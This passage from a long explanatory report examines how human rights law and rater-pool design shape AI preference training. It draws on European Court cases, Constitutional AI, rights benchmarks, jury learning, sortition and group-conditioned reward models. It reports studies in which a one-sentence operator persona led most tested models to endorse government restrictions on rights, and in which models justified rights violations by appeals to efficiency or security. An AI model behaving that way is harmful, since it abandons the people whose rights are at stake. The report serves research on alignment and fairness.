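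The Russian government argued that most Russians disapproved of homosexuality. According to Lexploria, a legal research service, the Court accepted that popular sentiment can matter when a state relies on public morals. But it saw a difference between using popular support to extend the Convention's guarantees and using it to narrow them. The Court reasoned that if a minority could exercise its rights only with the majority's acceptance, those rights would become "merely theoretical rather than practical and effective". It found a violation, and only the Russian judge dissented from the result, according to Bindmans, a London law firm.

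The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had reached the same view earlier. In an opinion that the Court reproduced in *Bayev*, the commission wrote that hostility from even a large part of the public can't justify restricting gay people's private lives or speech.

*Bayev* suggests an asymmetric rule for rater pools. Raters' judgments could help turn "no violation" into "violation", but could never cancel a violation that the law already recognises. In the example pool, where 36 of 100 raters see a violation, the majority could not override such a violation. The rule works less well when two people's rights conflict, as in disputes over hate speech. Giving the target more protection there means giving the speaker less, so somebody has to decide whose protection the rule should extend before the raters' judgments can help.

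The law can protect a minority defined by an unpopular objection rather than by ethnicity or religion. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Young, James and Webster v. the United Kingdom* (1981), three British Rail workers had lost their jobs because they refused to join a trade union. The Court held by eighteen votes to three, according to the record on Lexploria, that this breached their freedom of association. It stressed that democracy doesn't simply mean that the majority's view must always prevail, and that a fair balance has to protect minorities from abuse of a dominant position. The Court registry's *Guide on the case-law of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) confirms that neither the Convention nor the case law defines "minority". Developers therefore can't copy a list of minorities from the treaty, but they don't need one to recognise that an individual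 has a complaint.

The same guide shows that legal standards don't always favour the affected group. In *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005), a military police officer had shot two Roma fugitives. The Court didn't find that the killings themselves were discriminatory, because it couldn't rule out that he would have shot anyone under Bulgaria's permissive rules on firearms. In *Stoica v. Romania* (2008), where a police officer had ill-treated a Roma minor, the Court required the government to prove that race had played no part, and the government lost because it couldn't. Both outcomes depended on who had to prove what, which a rater who reads a paragraph and clicks "violation" or "no violation" never has to consider. A system trained on such rulings would learn to reject some complaints that most members of the affected group would uphold.

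### When the Court counts states

The Court does give some weight to how widely a position is shared. It leaves national authorities some latitude in applying the Convention, which lawyers call the *margin of appreciation*. This latitude depends partly on how far European states agree with each other. The more they agree, the less latitude a dissenting state has.

Cases on same-sex couples show how much agreement among states can matter. In *Schalk and Kopf v. Austria* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights observed that most member states did not yet give such couples legal recognition, and it found no violation. By the time of *Case of Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023), a majority did. The Grand Chamber relied on this continuing trend and the positions of several international bodies to hold that Russia had to offer same-sex couples some form of recognition, though Russia had wider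 discretion over the form. Agreement among states also played a part in *Bayev*, where Bindmans reports that the judges found a clear European consensus on people's right to identify as gay.

A national majority's moral views can still prevail over the practice of most other states. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the Court acknowledged that most of Europe allowed abortion on broader grounds than Ireland did. It nevertheless upheld Ireland's ban on abortions sought for reasons of health and well-being, because of the profound moral views of the Irish people. This is hard to reconcile with *Bayev*.

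Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer, criticised this approach in a 1999 article. He accepted that judges might defer to a state when a policy burdens its population generally, because the people affected can vote against it. That safeguard fails when a majority restricts a minority, and deference then returns the question to institutions the minority couldn't influence. Counting states does not solve the problem, since each state's position mostly reflects its own majority. A group that makes up 10% of the population in all 46 member states, and loses the argument in each one, gets none of the 46 votes. The count therefore leaves out the group's dissent, as a bare pooled label would.

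Defenders can reply that states express their positions through legislation and court rulings, which people have argued over, and that counting those positions has often widened protection, as it did in *Fedotova*. That helps groups whose position is improving in many countries, but does little for a group that is unpopular everywhere, because no trend in its favor ever begins. A model trained on Strasbourg judgments would learn this pattern, and its answers about same-sex couples would depend on whether its data ended in 2010 or in 2023.

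### Getting a written standard into a model

A developer can train on legal texts and past rulings, or pay lawyers to label examples. The cheaper method uses a model's own judgments, and Anthropic's researchers described it in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI:

1. The developers prompt a model for harmful answers, have it criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite it, and then train it on the rewritten versions.
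2. The retrained model produces pairs of answers. A second model reads each pair alongside one principle, drawn at random from a set of sixteen, and gives a probability that each answer fits it better.
3. The developers train a reward model on those probabilities, mixed with human raters' judgments of helpfulness, and use it for reinforcement learning as usual.

For the prisoner's complaint, the principle could be the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment. The feedback model's probability then replaces the 36% that came from the raters. Suppose that it gives "violation" 60%. The later stages treat this number just as they treat a split among people, so with $\beta=0.1$ and an even start the odds become

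$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.40}\right)^{10}\approx 58,$$

and the trained system finds a violation about 98% of the time. At 45% it would do so about 12% of the time. A modest difference in how the feedback model reads one phrase can therefore reverse the finding. The 2022 researchers met a related problem. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

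How much human rights law enters this process depends on what the developers write down. Anthropic took several principles in its 2023 constitution directly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including one that favoured the answer that most opposed torture, slavery and degrading treatment. The much longer constitution that replaced it in January 2026 relies more on explanation and judgment, and lists privacy, equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among many values for the model to weigh. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec names international human rights law as one inspiration for the model's default objectivity, and instructs the model to state clearly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong.

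These are rules of conduct for a general assistant, not a code written for deciding complaints. An instruction to condemn violations doesn't help a system recognise one. A list of values to weigh also differs from rights as Dworkin understood them, because a value on such a list can be outweighed by enough of the others. For most rights, weighing is fairly close to legal practice, since courts weigh free speech against public safety. But the law allows no weighing for the ban on torture.

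### How well models handle the standards

Thais and colleagues built their benchmark, HumRightsBench, to find out whether models can reason from human rights law. So far it is a pilot on the right to water. One scenario describes an informal settlement with a few unreliable standpipes, where the state has put its money into large industrial projects. The team put the questions to each model five times in May 2026, with these results for the three commercial systems:

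| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the failure or breached obligation (first wording) | 47.3% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| The same (second wording) | 59.5% | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Pick the legal rule that applies | 77.4% | 71.5% | 76.5% |
| Rank several rules by authority and relevance | 18.0% | 22.5% | 24.0% |
| Propose remedies | 52.0% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| All tasks | 50.8% | 53.7% | 57.7% |

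The models could usually name the right treaty article, but among the multiple-choice questions they did worst at recognising what had gone wrong. Their scores for ranking the rules were the lowest of all. Thais and colleagues expected this, because an answer counted as correct only if it closely matched the reference order. They also concede that ranking rules hardly tests whether a model can apply them to facts. All three companies have since released stronger models, so the scores describe only the versions tested.

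For *UDHRBench* (2026), Raad, Morssy and colleagues put 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, a Qatari model, and labelled all 4,496 answers by hand. They labelled 42% of Grok's answers as misaligned with the Declaration, 36% of Gemini's, 11% of ChatGPT's and 10% of Fanar's. The team designed the questions as a stress test, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Few of the misaligned answers openly rejected a right. Most reached a prohibited result by appealing to efficiency, security or scientific neutrality. The team then asked models to judge the answers, and the best judge, a small OpenAI model, scored 89.8% on *weighted F1*, a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

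The 89.8% score on UDHRBench and the 55% score on HumRightsBench measure different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that models judge rights better than they reason about them. In HumRightsBench, a model must identify the specific legal failure from the facts. In UDHRBench, the judge classifies an answer that has already been written, with any objectionable reasoning visible, as aligned or not. Two thirds of the answers are aligned, and a judge that approved everything would score about 54%, which is the baseline for the 89.8%.

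That test also excluded the hard cases, because Raad and colleagues removed every answer they had labelled partially aligned. When they separately gave the judges 711 of these borderline answers, the OpenAI model labelled 62% misaligned, while Fanar, given identical instructions, labelled 91% aligned. The choice of judge could therefore decide the finding on complaints about which reasonable people disagree.

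Neither benchmark tests whether a model can reach a finding the way a court does. A court has to start from disputed facts, and it may conclude that nobody breached anything. The questions in HumRightsBench are about which failure is most present, which assumes that there is one, so a model that saw violations everywhere would not score any lower.

### Limits on rights, and who is asking

Most human rights allow some limits, so a system has to tell lawful limits from unlawful ones. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 144 invented scenarios in which a government restricts a right. They translated each scenario into seven other languages and scored the models' written answers from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

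Models accepted restrictions on rights more readily in emergencies, especially after natural disasters. This may not be an error, because the main treaties let states suspend some rights in a public emergency. The models also accepted limits on economic and social rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. That is harder to justify, although treaties let states fulfil many social rights gradually, as resources permit.

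Human rights law gives no reason for answers to depend on the language of the question, yet GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Personas had a larger effect. Samway and colleagues told each model to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, this moved the average score by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3, one of the more protective models by default at 2.27, scored close to 5 with the government persona, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4. A written standard is supposed to bind whoever is in power, but a one-sentence instruction from the operator was enough to override it in most of these models.

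The scenarios always described the people affected as just "people", so they don't show whether models would restrict a minority's rights more readily than everyone's. That is the most important comparison for an under-represented group.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compares five older models' answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in different countries, and checks the models' answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The Declaration was violated by 11.9% of answers from GPT-4, whose values were relatively close to those of WEIRD countries, and by 15.6% of answers from BLOOM, the least WEIRD model. Zhou and colleagues infer that broader cultural representation can bring discriminatory beliefs with it, such as that a man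 who can't father children is not a real man. They suggest embedding human rights principles through Constitutional AI as a partial remedy.

If this is right, it is a serious argument for training on law instead of using a more diverse rater pool, because including more cultures could leave women and other vulnerable people within them worse off. The evidence is thin, though. GPT-3.5 was about as WEIRD as GPT-4, but its violation rate was 13.9%, almost the same as the 14.0% for Qwen, one of the least WEIRD models. Some of the violations are also doubtful. The study counted it as a violation when GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running for office, although the models were describing an abuse, not approving of it.

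### The raters behind the law

In each of these studies, a person or a model had to decide what the law requires, or at least what a model's answer meant. The studies used quite different sources for these decisions.

| Study | Source of the reference judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Thais and colleagues | Human rights experts, up to six for a scenario and none for three scenarios | Close to chance when two raters scored remedies |
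| Raad and colleagues | Two team members, who had also written the questions | 82% on 270 answers that both labelled |
| Samway and colleagues | GPT-4.1, checked by two machine learning students | 56% exact agreement between the students |
| Zhou and colleagues | Majority vote of GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, checked by two team members | 88% on 150 answers, with an expert for the rest |

Zhou and colleagues decided what violates human rights by a majority vote of three models, all of which were also being tested. For a human comparison, Samway and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate 20 of the scenarios. Pairs of students gave the same score only 21% of the time, and the students' average scores ranged from 2.10 to 3.60. When a model's score differs from the mean of four such people, it is hard to say whether the model or the people are wrong about human rights.

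HumRightsBench has the best claim to expert raters, since it required them to have at least two years of human rights study or practice. The team recruited sixteen, ten through technology policy communities and six through personal contacts. All were unpaid, and many dropped out. The experts gave a passing mark to 91% of the questions on naming the right rule but to only 63% of those on ranking rules. Experienced lawyers may well accept a treaty's text and still disagree about how to apply it.

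UDHRBench shows what can happen when very few people interpret the Declaration. One question asked whether the state could justifiably detain someone who had made credible public death threats but had committed no violence. Grok and Gemini supported detention, and Raad and colleagues labelled both answers misaligned because, they said, Article 9 explicitly prohibits detention for anticipated conduct. Article 9 prohibits "arbitrary" detention and doesn't mention anticipated conduct. The European Convention allows detention, under judicial control, where it is reasonably necessary to prevent an offence, and in many countries a credible death threat is already a crime. A lawyer trained in Strasbourg case law could therefore give the answer that the benchmark labels misaligned. A model trained on these labels would learn two people's reading of the Declaration as if it were human rights law.

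Interpretation therefore brings back a rater pool, though usually a much smaller one, and gives power to whoever controls the writing and reading of the standards. The strongest reply is that legal interpreters work under constraints that ordinary raters don't have. Judges must tie a finding to a provision, answer the losing side's arguments and explain any departure from earlier rulings, and they publish their dissents. The disagreement of three judges in *Young, James and Webster* is still on record forty-five years later, whereas a majority label keeps no record of the 36 raters in the example pool. A developer could copy some of this by requiring raters to cite the provision they relied on and by keeping their disagreements in the data. Each judgment would cost more to collect, but the developer could see whether two raters had read the same words differently or had seen different facts.

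## The case for choosing who sits on the jury

Developers choose whose judgments count, whether they train a system on two experts' readings of the Declaration or on those of whichever raters sign up. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that developers should make this choice openly. Their method, also called jury learning, predicts how each rater would judge a case and then combines the predictions for a chosen set of raters. The developer has to state which people make up that set, and in what proportions.

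The researchers built it for toxic online comments, not rights complaints. Raters in their dataset disagree 35.9% of the time about whether a comment is toxic. An ordinary classifier learns the view of the largest group, and the people who deploy it may never find out who dissented.

### Twelve seats and a hundred juries

Jury learning needs data that show who gave each judgment and which groups that person belongs to. Gordon and colleagues used a dataset that Deepak Kumar and colleagues had published in 2021. In it, 17,280 raters scored 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Five people scored each comment, and most raters scored about 20. The method then works as follows:

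1. The developers train a model of every rater. A language model turns a comment into a list of numbers. A recommender system, the kind of software that predicts which films a viewer will like, combines this with a list for the rater's groups and another for the individual. The group list lets the system borrow from similar people when it has little data on this rater, and the individual list captures how the rater differs from them.
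2. The practitioner describes who should fill each of 12 seats. A description can be as broad as "Black" or as narrow as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". It can also use qualifications, if the dataset has them, so a developer could reserve seats for human rights lawyers.
3. The system randomly draws raters who fit the descriptions, predicts the score each would give, and averages the 12 scores. For yes-or-no questions it takes a majority vote.
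4. It repeats the draw, keeping the same composition, until it has 100 juries. The final answer is the median of their averages.

Taking the median stops a few eccentric jurors or bad predictions from deciding the case. It offers much less protection if the model misjudges a whole group in the same way. The system also reports how many of the juries agreed, so a judge can see, for example, that 15 out of 100 went the other way. Preference training tends to remove this kind of warning.

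### How well the model knows its jurors

Gordon and colleagues tested the jury model on 5,000 comments it hadn't seen in training, and measured the average distance between the score it predicted for a rater and the score that rater gave. An ordinary classifier, which predicts one score per comment for everybody, was off by 0.90 points, and the jury model was off by 0.61. The error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. For Asian raters it fell from 0.83 to 0.62, so the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared.

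Most of this improvement came from recognising individual raters. When the researchers removed the raters' identities and kept only their groups, the error was 0.81, so group membership alone accounted for less than a third of the gain.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) confirmed this and took it further in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. (The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what a person thinks from their group's average.) Using 5,002 raters from the same dataset, they added information about gender, age, education or sexual orientation to models of individual raters. This didn't significantly improve the models, and shuffling people into random groups worked about as well. The finding doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because the earlier team tested what individual data add to group data, while the later team tested what group data add to individual data.

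Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, then tested whether a model could predict the ratings of people who weren't in its training data. They trained Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering tasks such as judging offensiveness and politeness. Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people it had trained on, but mainly for those whose combination of traits was unique, so that the description identified them individually. For new raters it barely helped.

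Each "minority" seat therefore holds a model of a particular person. If the pool has ten minority raters, every minority juror on all 100 juries models one of those ten, and choosing the jury's composition can't add anyone the selector didn't recruit.

The original gain also needs correcting. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) matched the error of 0.61 on the same dataset, but its best text-only model had an error of 0.75. Information about the rater therefore reduced the error by 0.14, about half the 0.29 reduction in the 2022 comparison. This correction is rough because the two baselines differ in design, but a better language model evidently achieves some of the same improvement without information about the rater.

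A finding depends on the jury's combined answer. To test how well the model predicts that answer, Gordon and colleagues found 550 cases in which ten raters had scored the same comment, and treated each group of ten as a jury. The model's predictions of the juries' average scores were off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. But the raters never spoke to each other, and the modelled jurors don't either. The method can therefore estimate what twelve people would say separately, which isn't necessarily what they would decide after arguing about it.

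### What moderators did with the seats

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 people who moderate online communities to each compose a jury for an imaginary platform, using race, gender and political affiliation. They analysed 16 of the juries, excluding two because the moderators had taken the category "Other" to mean "anyone". Thirteen of the moderators said they were aiming for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as high in the juries as in the dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high.

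On average, 13.6% of decisions flipped between toxic and non-toxic when these juries replaced the ordinary classifier. Pairs of raters disagreed more often about the comments that flipped (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

I would expect some of those reversals even if the same people had sat on the jury. The comparison also changes the jurors and the model that makes the predictions at the same time.

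 A jury with the same make-up as the dataset would probably have reversed some decisions too.

A reversal isn't necessarily an improvement either. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes a jury rule as a way of inferring toxicity, which researchers can't observe, from observable ratings. Juries with different members apply different ideas of toxicity, and no independent measurement settles which is right. A rights complaint is slightly easier to check, because a court may have ruled on similar facts.

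### Juries that change with the case

One fixed jury can't give priority to whichever group a case concerns. Gordon and colleagues therefore let the jury's composition depend on the input. In their example, six seats stay the same and the other six vary, so a comment with the #MeToo hashtag gets six more women and one about Black Lives Matter gets six more Black jurors. A rights system could do the same, reserving seats for Roma raters when a complaint concerns the treatment of Roma people.

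Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that a practitioner choosing a jury may fail to identify the group under attack, or may pick jurors who confirm what the practitioner already believes. They automate the choice of jurors and always consult the affected group.

They give two reasons for doing so. Members of that group bear the harm, and they probably have the most relevant experience of it. In Coyne's terms, the first reason gives members authority and the second makes their judgments evidence. The second is easier to test. A rater who has often heard a polite phrase used as an insult may recognise the insult when others don't, and the same could be true of a landlord's excuse or a police officer's reason for a search.

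Their system uses two models. One identifies the group or groups a comment might harm. The other predicts how individual raters would score the comment, given their demographic details and their answers to a short survey about life online. The system then selects the predicted scores of raters who belong to the identified group.

The second part reduced the error on individual ratings by 22%, from 0.88 to 0.69, compared with a model given only the text. It also reduced by 33% the error in predicting how widely a comment's raters disagreed. Using both parts reduced the error on the affected group's average score by 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59. Better estimates of disagreement are useful because they show when the affected group is itself divided.

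Finding the right group was harder. On 100 comments the researchers labelled by hand, the first model named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. A third of the groups it missed were racial. In roughly one case in five, then, the jury seats would go to people with no special connection to the harm, and the right group could be even harder to identify when a complaint never mentions ethnicity.

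Some of the 22% may again come from recognising individual raters. Fewer than 9% of the combinations of survey answers and demographic details in the data belonged to more than one rater, so a full profile usually identified a single person. Adding identity numbers made Fleisig and colleagues' predictions worse, whereas it improved predictions in jury learning. They suspect that their language model makes better use of descriptions than of arbitrary numbers.

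Demographic details may matter less than they seem to. Jaggi, Fleisig and colleagues replaced them with guesses based on raters' survey answers. This barely changed the error for three of their four models, although the best model's error rose from 0.61 to 0.66. But a selector needs people's real group membership to fill reserved seats, even if the model can predict their votes without it. In a country that persecutes a group, members of that group may not be able to identify themselves safely, so affected-group priority could be hardest to provide where people need it most.

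### Letting a lottery choose

Jury learning lets a practitioner choose the jury's composition, and the practitioner can use that choice to favour a result. *Sortition*, selection by lottery under quotas, removes some of that discretion. Organisers of citizens' assemblies use it to draw a panel that resembles the population from an unrepresentative set of volunteers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies it to raters.

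They started with 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset that pairs people's preferences between chatbot answers with details about the people. They set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, allowing each proportion to deviate by a tenth. The largest panel that could meet all these quotas had 145 members. The quotas apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of Muslims but no Muslim women.

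Many panels may satisfy the quotas. The algorithm searches for the lottery over them that makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Sana and colleagues' *hard panel* scheme uses this lottery to draw one panel and trains only on its members' preferences, weighted equally. Their *soft panel* scheme trains on every rater's preferences, weighted by that rater's chance of selection.

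In the earlier pool of 100 raters, for example, ten come from a minority that makes up 20% of the population. The largest panel with the right proportions has 50 members: all ten minority raters and 40 of the 90 others. Each minority rater is certain to be on it, and each of the others has a 44% chance. The hard scheme discards the 50 raters who are not on the panel. The soft scheme keeps all 100 but gives each majority-group rater a weight of 0.44. Either way, the minority supplies 20% of the total weight.

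To test whether this changes a model's behaviour, the researchers trained Llama models of three sizes and compared their answers with a 75-clause constitution. About 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on its rules in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, then ranked the models' answers five times per question. For the largest model, the hard-panel version beat the version trained on all raters 61.8% of the time, and the soft-panel version beat it 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

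The gap between these results is odd, because the two schemes have the same target. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft objective equals the average of the hard objective over all the panels that the lottery could draw. Better representation alone therefore doesn't explain why the hard panel did so much better. They trained on only one panel, so it may have been a lucky draw, or repeating a small dataset many times may help. They did rule out the� explanation that the hard panel's training simply changed the model more, because the order of the models stayed the same when they shortened that training to make the changes similar in size. The 52.0% is probably the safer estimate of how much representation contributes, and it implies a small effect.

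The panel matched the demographic proportions of the United States, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the country, and it isn't obvious that a British Catholic can represent an American one. The test also measures agreement with rules that a broad public voted for, so a model could do better on it while treating a persistent minority worse.

### How many seats it takes

Sortition gives the minority in the example its proportional share of the raters, but only 42% of the panel see a violation, so the minority is still outvoted.

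A 12-seat jury can depart from the population's proportions. Suppose that $m$ seats go to the affected group, that a fraction $p$ of its members see a violation, and that a fraction $q$ of other people do. On average, more than half of the jury sees a violation when

$$\frac{mp+(12-m)q}{12}>\frac{1}{2},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad m>\frac{6-12q}{p-q}.$$

With the example's rates, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.3$, the right-hand side is exactly 4, so the group needs five seats, while a proportional share would be 2.4. The table also shows how often a single randomly drawn jury would reach the seven votes needed for "violation" if jurors vote independently.

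| Minority seats out of 12 | Average share who see a violation | Juries with at least seven votes for a violation | Median jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 13% | none |
| 3 | 45% | 22% | none |
| 4 | 50% | 35% | tied |
| 5 | 55% | 52% | violation |
| 6 | 60% | 70% | violation |

Five seats give the affected group about twice its share of the population but only a narrow win. Because 52% is close to half, a different set of 100 juries could easily have a tied median.

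The number of seats needed also depends on how the rest of the population judges. Three seats would be enough if 40% of the majority group saw a violation, but it would take seven if only 10% did. A divided affected group also needs more seats, and would need nine if only 60% of its members saw a violation. No single quota protects minorities in general, and the groups facing the least sympathetic majorities need the most seats.

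Jury learning includes a search that does this calculation in reverse. Given a jury and its decision, it finds the smallest change of seats that would produce the opposite decision. Gordon and colleagues measure the size of a change by squaring the number of seats each group gains or loses and adding the squares. In the example, a jury with two minority members would have to replace three majority-group jurors, a change of size $3^2+3^2=18$. If those three seats belonged to three different groups that judged alike, taking one from each would reduce the size to $9+1+1+1=12$, so the search tends to select changes that are spread over several groups.

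The search shows how much a finding depended on the choice of jurors. Complainants have good reason to question the jury's composition if they lost by one seat, but need other grounds if they would lose before almost any jury. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish their jury compositions so that people can contest them. They compare this to a Batson challenge, in which a party to a US trial objects that the other side removed jurors on forbidden grounds. Someone selecting a jury could also use the search to get the finding they wanted.

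### Judging one's own cause

Anyone who gives the affected group extra seats has to answer the old legal principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) applies this worry to hate speech, hypothesizing that members of the targeted group would wrongly flag ambiguous text to protect their own side, while outsiders would miss subtle attacks.

In *STAR* (2024), testers tried to provoke language models into breaking rules on hate speech and stereotypes. Members of the targeted group judged that a rule had been broken in 45% of cases, and other raters in 30%. The two sets of raters often disagreed when the text only alluded to the group or used a "positive" stereotype. Members of the group may understand such cases better, but these cases also leave the most room for bias, so the percentages can't show which raters were right. *Human and LLM Biases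 in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found a mild tendency for raters to report more hate against their own group than outsiders did, though not in every group.

If loyalty were the main cause, members should generally rate attacks on their own group as worse than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found this for content about Asian people, but outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did. Extra seats for those groups could lead to fewer removals, which would sometimes protect their own speech, such as their use of reclaimed slurs. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, warns that even comparing insiders with outsiders treats all members of a group as if they experienced hate in the same way.

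Belonging to a group is also different from being a party to the case. In 1975 a law firm accused of sex discrimination asked Constance Baker Motley, a federal judge in New York, to step aside because she was a black woman who had worked on civil rights. She refused, saying that every judge has a race and a sex, so no judge could hear the case if those were grounds for removal. Her reasoning also applies to majority-group jurors, who may benefit from the disputed practice or have voted for the government that introduced it.

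Five seats also aren't enough for the affected group to win alone. Finding a violation takes seven votes, so even if all five minority jurors agree, at least two of the other seven must vote with them. With seven seats, they could decide the case by themselves, and the objection would be much stronger.

Whether those other jurors are an adequate safeguard depends on how they treat unfounded complaints. Suppose that minority jurors see a violation in 85% of unfounded complaints, nearly as often as in genuine ones. If majority-group jurors see one in only 10% of unfounded complaints, the five-seat jury averages 41% and rightly finds no violation. If they see one in 30% of all complaints, whether genuine or not, the average is 53% and the jury upholds a complaint it should reject. Extra seats are therefore safest when the majority group notices too few violations but can still tell unfounded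 complaints from genuine ones.

The principle is hardest to answer when a case affects two groups. A religious employer and a gay employee may both have rights at stake, and giving one side's group more seats takes them from the other's. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has trouble with statements that set groups against each other. They recommend a more limited use, in which the affected group's predicted judgments help decide which cases go to a person. In the example, the complaint would go to a human judge if the majority found "no violation" but the affected group's score was 90% "violation". If the group was wrong, the judge would have spent time on an unnecessary review.

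## The case for learning each group's judgments separately

A developer needs a separate figure for each group to tell whether the affected group disagrees with everyone else. In the example, 90% of the minority, who bear the alleged harm, and 30% of the majority group see a violation, which gives a pooled figure of 36%. The pooled figure would also be 36% if 40% of the majority group and none of the minority saw one. Some researchers therefore argue that developers shouldn't merge groups' judgments before they know how the groups disagree. They would train a *group-conditioned model*, which learns a separate judgment for each group, and choose a rule for combining the judgments afterwards.

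Pooling doesn't avoid that choice but only leaves it implicit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

### Groups that developers know and groups they infer

If developers know each rater's group, they can split the data and train one reward model per group. This gets harder when people belong to several groups, as a Roma woman in prison does. Ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, and most would contain hardly any raters.

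Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this problem by keeping a separate set of answer probabilities for each group. When a rater arrives, the algorithm blends the sets for all of that rater's groups, then updates them from a single comparison. With enough data, no group's members would, on average, much prefer any fixed alternative to the model's answers. They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the satisfaction that the best fixed choice would give by the satisfaction the model achieved, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. The ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

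But a coffee recommender can give different people different answers. In one of Brodkey and colleagues' examples, two equally common types of user want opposite things. Any single answer satisfies half the users, while a model that is given each user's type satisfies everyone. A tribunal can't find a violation for minority readers and no violation for the rest, so it still has to combine the groups' judgments into one finding.

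Where the data don't record groups, developers can try to infer them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a method called expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with a fixed number of reward models, for example two.
2. Assign each rater to the model that gives that rater's choices the highest probability.
3. Retrain each model on the comparisons of its assigned raters, and repeat from step 2 until the results settle.

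Learning each group's judgments separately requires knowing which judgments came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way comparisons reveal the average preference but can't separate lasting disagreement from passing noise. Repeated judgments from the same person can separate them. Suppose 100 raters each judge the same case twice. If 36 firmly see a violation and the rest firmly don't, 36% will say "violation" both times. If all 100 are unsure and say "violation" 36% of the time, only about 13% will say it twice.

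Groups inferred from judgments consist of people who judge alike, and they may not share a social position. On the example complaint, sorting the raters into two clusters would probably separate the 36 who see a violation from the 64 who don't, and 27 of those 36 belong to the majority group. Clustering raters by their judgments on many kinds of complaint might isolate the minority group better, provided its members usually agree with each other.

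### What one reward cannot fit

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to quantify what a group loses when developers fit one reward to everybody. They assume that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, rewards are linear in features whose length is at most $D$, and data are unlimited. If $p_u$ is group $u$'s probability of preferring one answer to another and $\eta(u)$ is its share of the judgments, pooled training recovers the weighted average $\sum_u\eta(u)p_u$.

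They measure the difference between two groups by *total variation distance*, which for a choice between two answers is just the difference in probability. In the example it is $0.9-0.3=0.6$. Suppose that group $u$ is further from some group $j$ than any other group is, by a margin $\varepsilon$. The parameters $\phi^*$ of the pooled reward and $\phi_u^*$ of the group's own reward then satisfy

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

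With only two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the difference between their probabilities, $0.9-0.3=0.6$. For the minority, $\varepsilon(1-\eta(u))=0.6\times0.9=0.54$, which is the gap between its 90% and the pool's 36%. For the majority group it is $0.6\times0.1=0.06$, the gap between 30% and 36%. Dividing a gap in probabilities by $4D$ gives the smallest gap in parameters that could produce it, so the minority's minimum parameter gap is nine times the majority group's.

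A further bound concerns the trained system. A group's *alignment gap* is the reward it would get from a system trained for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the pooled system, with the KL penalty included in both. Chakraborty and colleagues state that

$$\text{Align-Gap}(u)\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2},$$

where $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix and $L_\pi$ is a constant from the proof. The guaranteed loss grows as a group becomes more distinctive or supplies less of the data, and as the KL penalty weakens. Their proof sketch goes through the square of the difference in rewards, so one would expect $\varepsilon(1-\eta(u))$ to appear squared as well. That would make the bound weaker, but the loss would still depend on the same things.

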